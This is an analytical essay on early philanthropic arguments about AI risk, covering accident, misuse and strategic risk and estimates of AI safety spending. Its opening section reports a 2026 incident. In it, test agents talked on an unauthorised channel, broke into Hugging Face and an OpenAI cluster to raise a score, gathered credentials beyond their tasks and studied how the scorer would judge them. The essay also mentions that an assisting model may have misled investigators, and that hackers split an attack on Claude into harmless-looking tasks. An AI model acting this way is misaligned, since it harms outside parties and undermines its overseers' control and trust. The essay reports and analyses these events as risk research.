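### What the incident says about the 2016 argument

Unfamiliar conditions explain part of what happened. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the unauthorised channel were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together. But agents had already begun communicating this way during training in May, so the behaviour was not simply a reaction to a new situation.

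The evidence on whether bad behaviour is hard to recognise is mixed. Many agents stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and one called it "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI had not been running its monitoring system on these tests, but it later ran the system over the records and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Wijk and colleagues did not check this claim. If it is right, the models of 2026 were easier to catch than Karnofsky feared, as long as somebody was monitoring them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and failed to act on them.

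Investigating afterwards was harder because the records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

Karnofsky worried that a system might pass its tests and go wrong after release. In this case the fault appeared during testing, where developers would want to find it, but the test was not properly sealed off and an outside company suffered the damage. OpenAI had also left out many of the protections its public products have. It later found that the settings it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise computer systems during the test more than a hundredfold, which is encouraging about released products.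 It is less encouraging that the agents put so much effort into working out how a scorer would judge them, since a good test result means less if the system can tell what the testers are looking for.

The incident also bears on the doubts in the 2015 report. AI companies now build agents deliberately, so the objection that AI might not act as an agent is no longer strong. The idea that a system would cheat harmlessly, by adjusting its own reward and going no further, also looks weaker after agents broke into another company's computers to improve a score. The expectation of gradual progress has held up better. Reward hacking took about ten years to go from a boat going round in circles to a coordinated break-in, and the behaviour behind the break-in was visible for weeks beforehand.

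None of this was close to a global catastrophe. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, which locked the remaining ones out on 13 July. Others later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and OpenAI stopped them after a security alert on 19 July. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. The agents were trying to pass a test. Some collected passwords and access that were useful to the group but unnecessary for their own tasks, which slightly resembles the resource-seeking that Bostrom described. Others refused to join in or objected to particular tactics. Wijk and colleagues did not study whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, or how the behaviour arose in training, so their work gives no basis for estimating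 the chance of a catastrophic accident.

One of Karnofsky's reasons for optimism was that people would take precautions, but events in July 2026 make this less convincing. A leading AI company already had protections that it later estimated would have caught the problem or made it much less likely, but it was not using them on the tests where the problem arose.

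## Misuse and strategic risks as a separate concern

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI wanting them to. A spy agency could use similar agents to break into the same company on purpose, and the victims might not be able to tell the difference. Karnofsky separated accidents from misuse in 2016, and Dewey added strategic risks a year later. The distinction matters to a funder because each kind of risk takes different work to prevent.

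In this vocabulary, an accident happens when an AI system does something its makers did not intend. Misuse happens when a system does what its users want and the users want something bad. Strategic risks come from how governments, companies and other powerful actors respond to the prospect of transformative AI, for example by racing to build it first. These responses can cause harm even if the AI works as intended and nobody wants harm. The harm could also come before the AI exists, if a government went to war to stop a rival from building it.

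A practical way to tell these risks apart is to ask whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took this approach in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Their category of "structural" risk is close to Dewey's strategic risk but also covers harms such as the growth of monopolies. They argued that changing the conduct of one person or company often leaves a structural risk about as large as before. They compared such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

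| Risk | Does the AI do what its users want? | Does anyone intend the harm? | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | No | No | More careful engineering, testing and monitoring |
| Misuse | Yes | Usually | Keeping the technology from malicious users, or deterring them |
| Strategic | Perhaps, if the AI exists yet | Often not | Rules or agreements that change the incentives of several actors at once |

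The categories overlap in practice. Dewey discussed both misuse by a leading government and accidents that racing makes more likely as part of the strategic problem.

### Cases that are hard to place

Suppose a government uses AI to read millions of private messages and pick out its critics. The system does what the officials want, so this is misuse if one agrees that the purpose is bad, though the officials would probably call it public safety. Privacy can also disappear without anyone intending harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that AI may make personal data easier to collect, share and sell. If every company collects more because its rivals do, one company's restraint makes little difference, and the problem is structural.

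A rushed launch that fails is harder to classify, because the failure is an accident but competition caused the rush. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

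Some researchers dislike the word "accident" for such cases because it seems to excuse the company. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* suggested placing catastrophes due to negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. It seems most useful to call the rushed launch an accident with a strategic cause, since a funder could then support both safer engineering and rules that reduce the pressure to hurry.

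Dividing AI risks only into accidents and misuse leaves out cases such as a pre-emptive strike. If one country bombs another's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead in AI, no AI system has malfunctioned and nobody has misused one.

### What Amodei suggested in 2015

GiveWell's staff had already raised such dangers in the 2015 report, in a short passage headed "Peace, security, and privacy". They mentioned cyberattacks on the growing number of internet-connected devices and governments' use of machine learning to analyse surveillance data. In a footnote they quoted Steinhardt, who feared that a small group with AI tools could take over internet-connected cars and use them as weapons in an attack that would be hard to detect in advance. He also thought access to AI would be very difficult to control because, unlike nuclear weapons, it needs no particular raw material.

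Software is easy to copy, as he said, but building the strongest systems takes large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can restrict. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The staff thought an advanced AI system might improve or even automate how a country manages and plans its military operations, with consequences different from those of autonomous weapons. If one nation expected another to make such an advance, the expectation alone could destabilise relations between them, including nuclear deterrence. Amodei, then a research scientist at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory, suggested that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, and also one of the hardest to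 address. The staff grouped this risk with weapons and social control, but Amodei was describing a strategic danger, in which the harm comes from what rivals expect of each other.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe later explained how this could happen. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side having enough weapons survive an attack to retaliate. If AI can process enough data to track missiles and submarines that used to be safe, a government may fear losing them and feel pressure to act first in a crisis.

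Invented numbers can illustrate the pressure to strike first. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if its rival struck first, and 60 if it struck first itself, because the rival would still retaliate. If the chance that the rival will strike is *q*, the expected damage from waiting is 100 × *q*, so striking first looks better only when *q* is above 60%. Now suppose AI can locate most of the rival's missiles, so that the country would suffer only 20 units if it struck first. Striking first then looks better whenever *q* is above 20%. Each side knows the other can do the same calculation, which is a reason to raise its estimate of the chance that the other will strike, even if neither wants a war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the plausibility of the nuclear scenario remained to be seen.

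The staff wrote that the organisations most active on AI risk, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had not focused much on these scenarios. They thought such risks might be as important as loss of control. Their evidence was thin, because the footnote cites only a conversation with Amodei, who also reviewed and approved the paragraph. A single adviser was therefore behind both the claim that the risk was serious and the claim that others had neglected it. Later writers partly support him. Dewey said in 2017 that effective altruists had historically given strategic risks less emphasis, and in 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe found that most social scientists had been slow to pay attention to AI.

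### Misuse in the May 2016 posts

Karnofsky thought the possible damage from misuse was almost unlimited, but he had much less to propose about it than about accidents, for which he could list technical problems that researchers were ready to work on. He wanted institutions with policy expertise to develop "frameworks" for misuse by working through different scenarios for transformative AI. They would ask how governments, companies and individual researchers should act in each scenario, and would work with machine learning researchers to identify signs that one was becoming more likely. He thought nearer-term problems, such as the abuse of surveillance and drones, could be a starting point.

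By May 2016 the project had held only initial conversations about which kinds of misuse to worry about most. Karnofsky was also cautious about funding discussion of misuse because he feared it would encourage bad regulation. He warned that misuse should not dominate people's thinking about AI any more than it should for other powerful technologies.

He hoped that technical research would help indirectly, because once researchers found promising ways to prevent accidents, people could turn their attention to misuse. That is plausible, but success against accidents could also make misuse worse, since a system that reliably does what its operators want is a better tool for every operator, including a dictator. This is a good reason to work on misuse before the technical problems are solved.

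The 2016 post had no separate heading for strategic risk. Karnofsky mentioned racing once, as a reason institutions might not take enough precautions, and did not discuss arms races between governments or pre-emptive war. Little had been written on these subjects, so it was reasonable for him to put most of his effort into accidents, where he could find researchers to fund. But the 2015 report had already included Amodei's warning, so the danger was known and deserved more space in the main post.

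### Dewey's account of strategic risk

Dewey put strategic risks first in his 2017 talk. He thought AI might become the main way people influence the world. If so, whoever leads in AI could gain a great deal of power, and influence could shift between countries or industries. He expected a strong chance of arms races, races to develop the technology, or pre-emptive conflict as governments and companies noticed this.

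Dewey then described two ways a race to develop advanced AI could end badly. The first, which he classed as misuse, is that a government or company with a large lead might use it against the interests of most people, for instance by changing who holds resources and rights. The second is that racing makes accidents more likely, because a developer that spends time and money on safety has less to spend on winning.

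A simple model, which is not Dewey's and uses invented numbers, shows how careful companies can end up in a careless race. Two companies have equal budgets, and each can spend either everything on racing or half on safety. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending on racing, and winning is worth 100 points. The winner has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it spent half its budget on safety and a 20% chance if it spent nothing on safety. A disaster hurts both companies equally. The table gives each company's average result.

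| Cost of a disaster to each company | Both are careful | One races and the other is careful | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 45 each | 52 for the racer, 18 for the other | 30 each |
| 200 points | 40 each | 37 for the racer, 3 for the other | 10 each |

When the penalty for a disaster is 100 points, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each ends up with 30 points instead of 45. When the penalty is 200 points, each company does best by being careful if its rival is careful and racing if its rival races, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. Convincing them that the danger is serious therefore helps but may not be enough, because each also needs some way to see what the other is doing.

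An audience member asked how building a field of research would prevent such a race. Dewey answered tentatively that he wanted to avoid people improvising plans once a crisis had begun. Experts who had worked on the subject full-time could prepare detailed plans for groups to cooperate where they had common interests. This is sensible, but good plans do not give anyone the authority to carry them out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that a country can use regulators and courts to reduce competitive pressure on its own companies, but no legitimate authority stands above countries.

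Dewey also admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". The work needed people who understood geopolitics, global governance and the history of technology policy and had a good working knowledge of machine learning. He knew of no academic discipline that already had such people. The project's activities were "pretty scattered and experimental". It was funding the Future of Humanity Institute, talking to governments, think tanks and companies, and making a few trial grants to see who would be productive. He was much more confident about research on accidents, since university departments already employed people with the right skills.

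Dewey's answer to a question about openness shows why the field needed specialists. In 2017 OpenAI had a reputation for sharing its research, and someone asked whether Open Philanthropy's grant to it was a bet on openness. Dewey said it was not a strong vote in favour. Publishing AI research widely could help prevent a small group from gaining too much power, but if attack is easier than defence, it could also help one hostile actor do immense harm. Dewey thought that general reasoning alone could not settle the question, and that researchers needed to work through particular scenarios in detail.

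Later writers gave racing a more prominent place. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the sources of catastrophe into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. This splits what Karnofsky called accidents into those caused by careless organisations and those caused by systems that people cannot control. *TASRA* (2023) classifies risks by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are united and whether they act deliberately. Under this classification, a race between companies is a problem of actors who are not united, even if each acts deliberately.

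### Why job loss and inequality ranked lower

Karnofsky put unemployment and inequality under "other risks" because widespread use of AI could cause them without any particular accident or misuse. In 2015 the staff had not examined them closely. A year later he tentatively ranked them lower because he expected the harm to be less extreme, somewhat less neglected, and gradual enough for people to respond.

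So far the harm has been fairly gradual. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that AI had not displaced workers on a wide scale, but that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This kind of effect leaves time to respond, although it is already hurting those young people.

The job figures changed slowly up to 2026, but change could still speed up. In 2017 Dewey pointed out that self-driving cars had spread more slowly than people who followed the technology expected. He worried that regulation and the need to reorganise markets might hold a technology back for years while laboratories kept improving it, and that its effects could then arrive in one large jump.

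The claim that economic damage would be less extreme is right about the worst cases, because lost jobs do not compare with a permanent dictatorship or a war between nuclear powers. But Karnofsky's own definition of transformative AI includes systems able to do most of the world's jobs at about the cost of employing people. An economic change that large could leave most people with little bargaining power and make it easier for a small group to take control. Dewey also thought job losses might provoke a dramatic government reaction, and gave autonomous trucks in the United States as an example. Economic harm may therefore matter most through its effects on politics, which Karnofsky did not discuss.

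The strongest argument in 2016 was neglect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that social scientists had been slow to study AI, with economics a notable exception, and labour economists were still publishing on it in 2026. A small funder would probably have added less to economics than to the study of arms races, which had hardly any specialists.

### Spying with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group of hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers got into a small number of their targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The hackers had broken the attack into tasks that looked harmless and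 told the model it was helping a security firm with defensive tests.

This is misuse in Karnofsky's sense, and it resembles the AI-assisted attacks that Steinhardt described in 2015. The damage was far less than a global catastrophe, and the model made mistakes, such as inventing login details that did not work. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers doubted that the AI had worked as independently as the company claimed.

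The case supports the argument against releasing models for anyone to download. Anthropic could notice the campaign and close the accounts because the hackers were using a model on its own service. If they had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, no developer would have been monitoring them. But some governments will be able to build strong models themselves, and controls on a company's service would not affect those models.

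### Attempts to slow the race in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei, who had warned about military rivalry as an adviser in 2015 and now led Anthropic, a company competing at the front of the field, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the leading companies should pace themselves and promised to match that commitment, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

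The evaluators address the problem of trust in the racing example by letting each company learn whether its rival is being careful. That would be enough only if the companies already feared a disaster more than they valued winning. The essay also bears on a doubt Dewey expressed in 2017. He said he saw no very good way to affect the speed of AI development, and that slowing it would take a concerted effort by a much larger community. By 2026 some developers were at least calling for such an effort. A sceptic could say that a slowdown suits companies that are already ahead.

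Governments had begun to treat surprise and misunderstanding as dangers too. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", a concern close to Amodei's in 2015.

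Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. The Chinese state media account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), was more general. It reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

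Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that an international norm needs a common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor compliance, and political means to punish violations. The Shenzhen agreement begins to define the problem. The line is still vague, since Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others of major actions and operations. He described no way for either country to check that a human had really made the other's decision, and no penalty if a human had not.

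Neither government agreed to slow down. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the leaders had not resolved big disagreements over AI chips and export controls. Back in Washington, Trump spoke of building safeguards with China and also said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He acknowledged that if the United States refused to sell advanced chips, China would develop its own.

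Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He thus treated misuse by a rival as a reason to race, which Karnofsky did not do in 2016.

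## How little was being spent on AI safety

In May 2016, Karnofsky called AI risk "highly neglected" but did not estimate how much the world was spending to reduce it. He described who worked on the risks, who funded that work and what seemed to be missing. He planned to publish a fuller description later and expected it to differ little from the one in the 2015 report.

Karnofsky wrote that most of the few organisations focused on the risks had ties to effective altruism. Neither the culture nor the institutions of mainstream machine learning encouraged researchers to take up the subject. The one large private donor he knew of, Elon Musk, had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company. Some government funders were interested but seemed to work under heavy constraints.

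Karnofsky claimed that the cause was highly neglected "in important respects". There could still have been plenty of relevant work elsewhere, so whether he was right depends on which work one counts.

### What the 2015 report counted

The largest gift in the 2015 report is Musk's $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in Boston, to pass on as research grants. The institute received about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million. The report also lists five organisations that worked on risks from AI.

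| Organisation | Main concern | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Large questions about humanity's future | Budget of about $1 million in 2013 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berkeley | Mathematical research to make smarter-than-human AI beneficial | $1,237,557 in donations in 2014 |
| Future of Life Institute, Boston | Threats to human survival, especially AI | No figure, new organisation |
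| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Threats that could cause human extinction | No figure, new organisation |
| One Hundred Year Study on AI, Stanford | Effects of AI on how people work and live | No figure, new organisation |

Musk's gift paid for a three-year programme, so it was worth about $3.3 million a year. On the figures available in May 2016, adding the two institutes gives a rough total of about $5.6 million a year. That total includes the Oxford institute's work on threats other than AI, but leaves out the new organisations and anyone working on safety inside a company.

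### Farquhar's estimate

Sebastian Farquhar published a more careful count on the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) blog in February 2017. He added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the danger that it would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. He put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. His table breaks this down by type of work, in millions of dollars.

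| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research, universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research, companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research, nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | no figure |
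| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

Farquhar probably swapped the rows for ethics and outreach by mistake. The table has outreach growing more than sixfold in 2017, but he wrote in the same post that outreach projects remained small.

In 2014 almost all the work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's growth and the first researchers at companies accounted for most of the increase in 2015. In 2016 the Future of Life Institute's grants reached university researchers, and Google DeepMind and probably OpenAI spent more. He counted more than 50 organisations that by then had a programme explicitly about AI safety.

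Most of these programmes were tiny. MIRI was still the largest research group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, which was more than a quarter of all the spending he found. DeepMind was probably second, with the equivalent of three to four full-time researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google research group, had perhaps 0.5 to 1.5. In total, the four organisations best known for technical work on the problem had between 10 and 14 people working on it.

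The share of the money spent on strategy fell from 46% in 2014 to 23% in 2016, although the dangers Amodei had described in 2015, such as military rivalry, are problems of strategy. Farquhar thought the share had probably fallen because it was harder to say how someone should train for strategy work than for technical research.

### How he counted

Farquhar included a project if it described itself as work on AI safety or if people in the field pointed it out to him. If an organisation worked on AI safety only part of the time, he estimated the share from its mix of projects. He tried to count money in the year the work happened, because a university may take months to start spending a grant. He assumed that every recipient of a Future of Life Institute grant spent none of it in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. A $100,000 grant awarded in 2015 therefore adds $37,000 to his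 2016 total.

Companies did not publish what they spent on safety, so Farquhar asked some of their researchers, and others outside the companies, how much time individuals spent on it. He then estimated spending at $300,000 a year for each full-time researcher, to cover overheads and computing as well as pay. He called this figure a very loose approximation.

At that rate, the $1.6 million he gives for companies in 2016 would pay for 5.3 researchers for a full year. That is roughly the number of people at the end of the year, but most of DeepMind's team had only just arrived, so the company figure looks somewhat high for 2016.

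Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table shows a 61% rise, which is another sign that the numbers are rough. Even with an error of $1 million or $2 million, the field would still be very small.

### Where the $9 million figure comes from

People often say that $9 million was spent on AI safety in 2017. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a 2023 forum post, gives that figure and credits the Centre for Effective Altruism. The figure most likely comes from the $9.09 million in the bottom row of Farquhar's table.

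Farquhar's headline forecast was $10.5 million, which is higher than the table's total. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a copy of the post, gives the same figure. The table leaves out the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs training in reasoning, because Farquhar could not find its 2017 budget. For his charts he assumed it would spend $1 million, which raises the total to $10.09 million but leaves about $0.4 million of the forecast unexplained.

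In *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI*, the mathematician Andrew Critch also arrived at about $9 million a year. He counted $5 million for technical research across 24 projects, with a median budget of $100,000, and $4 million for related efforts such as recruitment across 20 projects, with a median of $57,000. He added up entries in Farquhar's database, so his figure does not independently confirm the other. Critch noted that Farquhar defined this research much more liberally than he did.

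Both versions of the 2017 figure are forecasts from the first weeks of that year, and Farquhar called his "a very loose guess". The best figures for spending when Karnofsky was writing are $3.28 million for 2015, the last full year before his post, and $6.56 million for 2016.

### Compared with spending on AI as a whole

Nobody has a full figure for what the world spent on AI in 2016 either. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017) collects some partial figures. Investors put about $5 billion into AI startups that year in 658 deals, according to the data company CB Insights. The dollar total had grown more than eightfold since 2012. The US National Science Foundation expected to spend $194.9 million on the division that covers AI and two other subjects. According to one press report, the Pentagon planned to request $12–15 billion for AI weapons technology in its 2017 budget.

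Startup investment alone was about 760 times Farquhar's 2016 total for AI safety spending. Even if he had found only a tenth of the relevant spending, so that the true total was $65.6 million, the ratio would still be about 76 to 1.

But the two amounts measure different things. CB Insights counted firms that applied existing AI methods to advertising or healthcare, and startups spend investors' money on salespeople and offices as well as research. They may also spend it over several years, whereas Farquhar tried to count money as people spent it. However, the $5 billion leaves out research that companies such as Google paid for out of their own income, and most public funding outside the United States. AI Impacts had not checked the CB Insights data.

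Even a perfectly measured ratio would not show how much money safety research should get, because that depends on how hard the safety problems are. The ratio does support Karnofsky's description of a big field with a very small group at its edge, and it suggests that growth in AI was unlikely to slow while that group caught up.

Critch compared his $9 million figure for AI safety spending with a world output of about $75 trillion. He asked whether an outside observer would think it unreasonable for humanity to devote 1%, or even 0.1%, of its effort to preparing for machines more intelligent than itself. On his figures, 0.1% of world output would be $75 billion a year, but he wrote that throwing undirected money at the problem was not the answer.

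A later argument starts from how much people would pay to avoid dying. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* summarises a paper by the economist Charles Jones (three "OOMs", or orders of magnitude, are a factor of 1,000). US policymakers value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. This argument requires no concern for future generations, which answers one doubt about the 2016 case. It still assumes a figure for the risk, and spending on this scale only makes sense if it reduces the danger.

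### What belongs in the count

The strongest objection to calling the field neglected is that Farquhar left out much of the work that might have helped. He did not count mainstream computer scientists who studied verification (proving that a program meets its specification), transparency or security for reasons other than AI safety. He said it was hard to judge how relevant their work was or find out what it cost.

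This is awkward for the 2016 case, because Karnofsky's list of useful technical problems includes verification, transparency and robustness to unfamiliar inputs. A funder who pays for such research cannot fairly ignore everyone already doing it. If, for example, a third of the National Science Foundation's $194.9 million went to its "robust intelligence" programme, the part closest to AI, that programme received about $65 million in 2016. If only a tenth of its research helped with long-term safety, that would be $6.5 million, as much as everything Farquhar counted.

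Later estimates have the same difficulty. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the academic contribution in 2023 at about $1 million, excluding one special government programme, but gives a possible range of $220,000 to $64 million. The lower end includes only academics connected to effective altruism, and the upper end includes other academics too.

A single project can also change the total. Around the time of Farquhar's post, the MIT Media Lab announced a $27 million centre whose exact plans were still unclear. That is about four times the spending he found for all of 2016. Critch welcomed an initiative of the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, evidently the same one, but did not count it as research on aligning human-level AI.

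Still, mainstream research did not cover everything on Karnofsky's list. Engineers who verify car software have a reason to care about reliability, but not about whether a future system would seize control of its own reward signal. Computer science departments were also unlikely to study how governments should behave in a race to build transformative AI. Karnofsky's claim of neglect was therefore well supported for misaligned goals and strategy, but much weaker for robustness and verification. His phrase "in important respects" leaves room for this variation, but his conclusion that the cause as a whole was highly neglected does not.

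### Would the companies have filled the gap?

Another objection is that AI companies might have paid for the work themselves, but a funder in 2016 had little reason to rely on that. Companies already accounted for about a quarter of Farquhar's total, and Farquhar thought their teams might keep growing but knew of no public commitment to it. Karnofsky reported only that some private laboratories had expressed informal interest.

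The companies later spent much more. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London startup, were spending about $32 million a year on safety research in 2023, with a range of $19–54 million. The post multiplies the likely size of each team by a typical salary, then roughly doubles the result to cover other costs. The $32 million is 20 times the company figure for 2016, although part of the rise reflects higher costs per person. The post puts the annual cost of a safety researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI at about $600,000, twice what Farquhar had assumed.

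The companies filled only part of the gap. In 2022 Open Philanthropy alone gave about $73 million, more than twice what the four companies are estimated to have spent in 2023. The companies might not have spent that money if nobody had built up the field first, since several of the researchers they hired by 2016 came from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Future of Life Institute.

Those moves also distort the spending figures. Farquhar estimated that a lightly funded researcher at a nonprofit might cost roughly a tenth as much as the same person at OpenAI. If that person moved from a job costing $30,000 to one costing $300,000, measured spending would rise by $270,000 without adding a researcher to the field. Company researchers may also be more productive, because they have better equipment and more colleagues. Farquhar acknowledged that a researcher might conceivably be ten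 times as valuable at DeepMind as elsewhere.

This problem could not have produced most of the growth in 2016. Company spending rose by $0.9 million that year, out of a total increase of $3.28 million. Without that rise, spending would still have grown from $3.28 million to $5.66 million, or by 73%. The effect is also smaller for people who left well-funded nonprofits. MIRI spent $250,000 per research fellow in 2016, counting its whole budget, so a move from there to DeepMind would have changed the total much less.

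Spending on AI safety roughly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016, but it grew that fast only because it had started from almost nothing, so the growth did little to weaken the case for making AI risk a priority. If spending had kept doubling every year, it would have reached about $1.7 billion in 2024. Estimates for that year range from about $110 million to a little over $200 million, even though Open Philanthropy had by then become the largest donor.

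### What an extra dollar was worth

Funders care how neglected a problem is because the first people to work on it tend to pick the most promising projects, so each further dollar usually achieves less. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* describes a mathematical model, built by Max Dalton of the Centre for Effective Altruism, of how extra money and people turn into progress on AI safety. Such models work better for technical research than for strategy, because technical progress is easier to see and measure.

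In a simple model, every doubling of total spending brings the same amount of progress, so an extra dollar achieves half as much when total spending is twice as high. Spending on AI safety was $6.56 million in 2016 and, according to a forum tally, $111.2 million in 2024, about 17 times as much. Under this model, a dollar in 2016 would have achieved as much as about 17 dollars in 2024.

That number depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. All the rows except the last assume the same progress from each doubling.

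| Assumption | 2016 total | 2024 total | Value of a 2016 dollar, in 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as they stand | $6.56 million | $111.2 million | 17 |
| Leave out companies' own research in 2016 | $4.96 million | $111.2 million | 22 |
| Use Coefficient Giving's own figure for its 2024 commitments | $6.56 million | $215.6 million | 33 |
| Add $50 million of relevant mainstream research in each year | $56.56 million | $161.2 million | 3 |
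| Progress grows with the square root of spending | $6.56 million | $111.2 million | 4 |

The first two rows differ because the totals were calculated differently. Farquhar included company researchers, while the forum tally adds up grants and leaves out what companies spent on their own teams. He also counted money when it was spent, while the tally mostly counts grants when they are awarded, even if they last for years. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation.

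The third row corrects the biggest known error in the tally. The tally gives Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending as $63.6 million, but Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's commitments that year at $168 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and creating institutions). Part of the gap may come from a wider definition of what counts.

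The fourth row matters most for judging the 2016 case. Its $50 million figure is invented, but the earlier example of a single US programme shows that it is not absurd. If mainstream researchers were already doing that much relevant work, the advantage of giving early falls from 17 to about 3. In that case, Open Philanthropy could still have been right to start early, but not because few others were funding relevant work.

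The example also assumes that someone could have spent the extra dollar well in 2016. A young field may have too few trained people to use more money, in which case the first grants may achieve less than later ones.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

The best recent figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is a website where donors fund projects in public. The bulletin covers only funders, and many of its numbers are best guesses from public information.

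| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
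| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The totals are simple sums, and they probably count some money twice, because some funders give to one another and Longview mostly advises other donors. The estimates can also change quickly. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimated that Longview would direct $350 million in 2026, by doubling the rise in its lifetime total during the first half of the year. By November the estimate was $200 million. The OpenAI Foundation had not yet published a list of the grants behind its row, and its programme includes AI's effects on young people, which Farquhar would not have counted.

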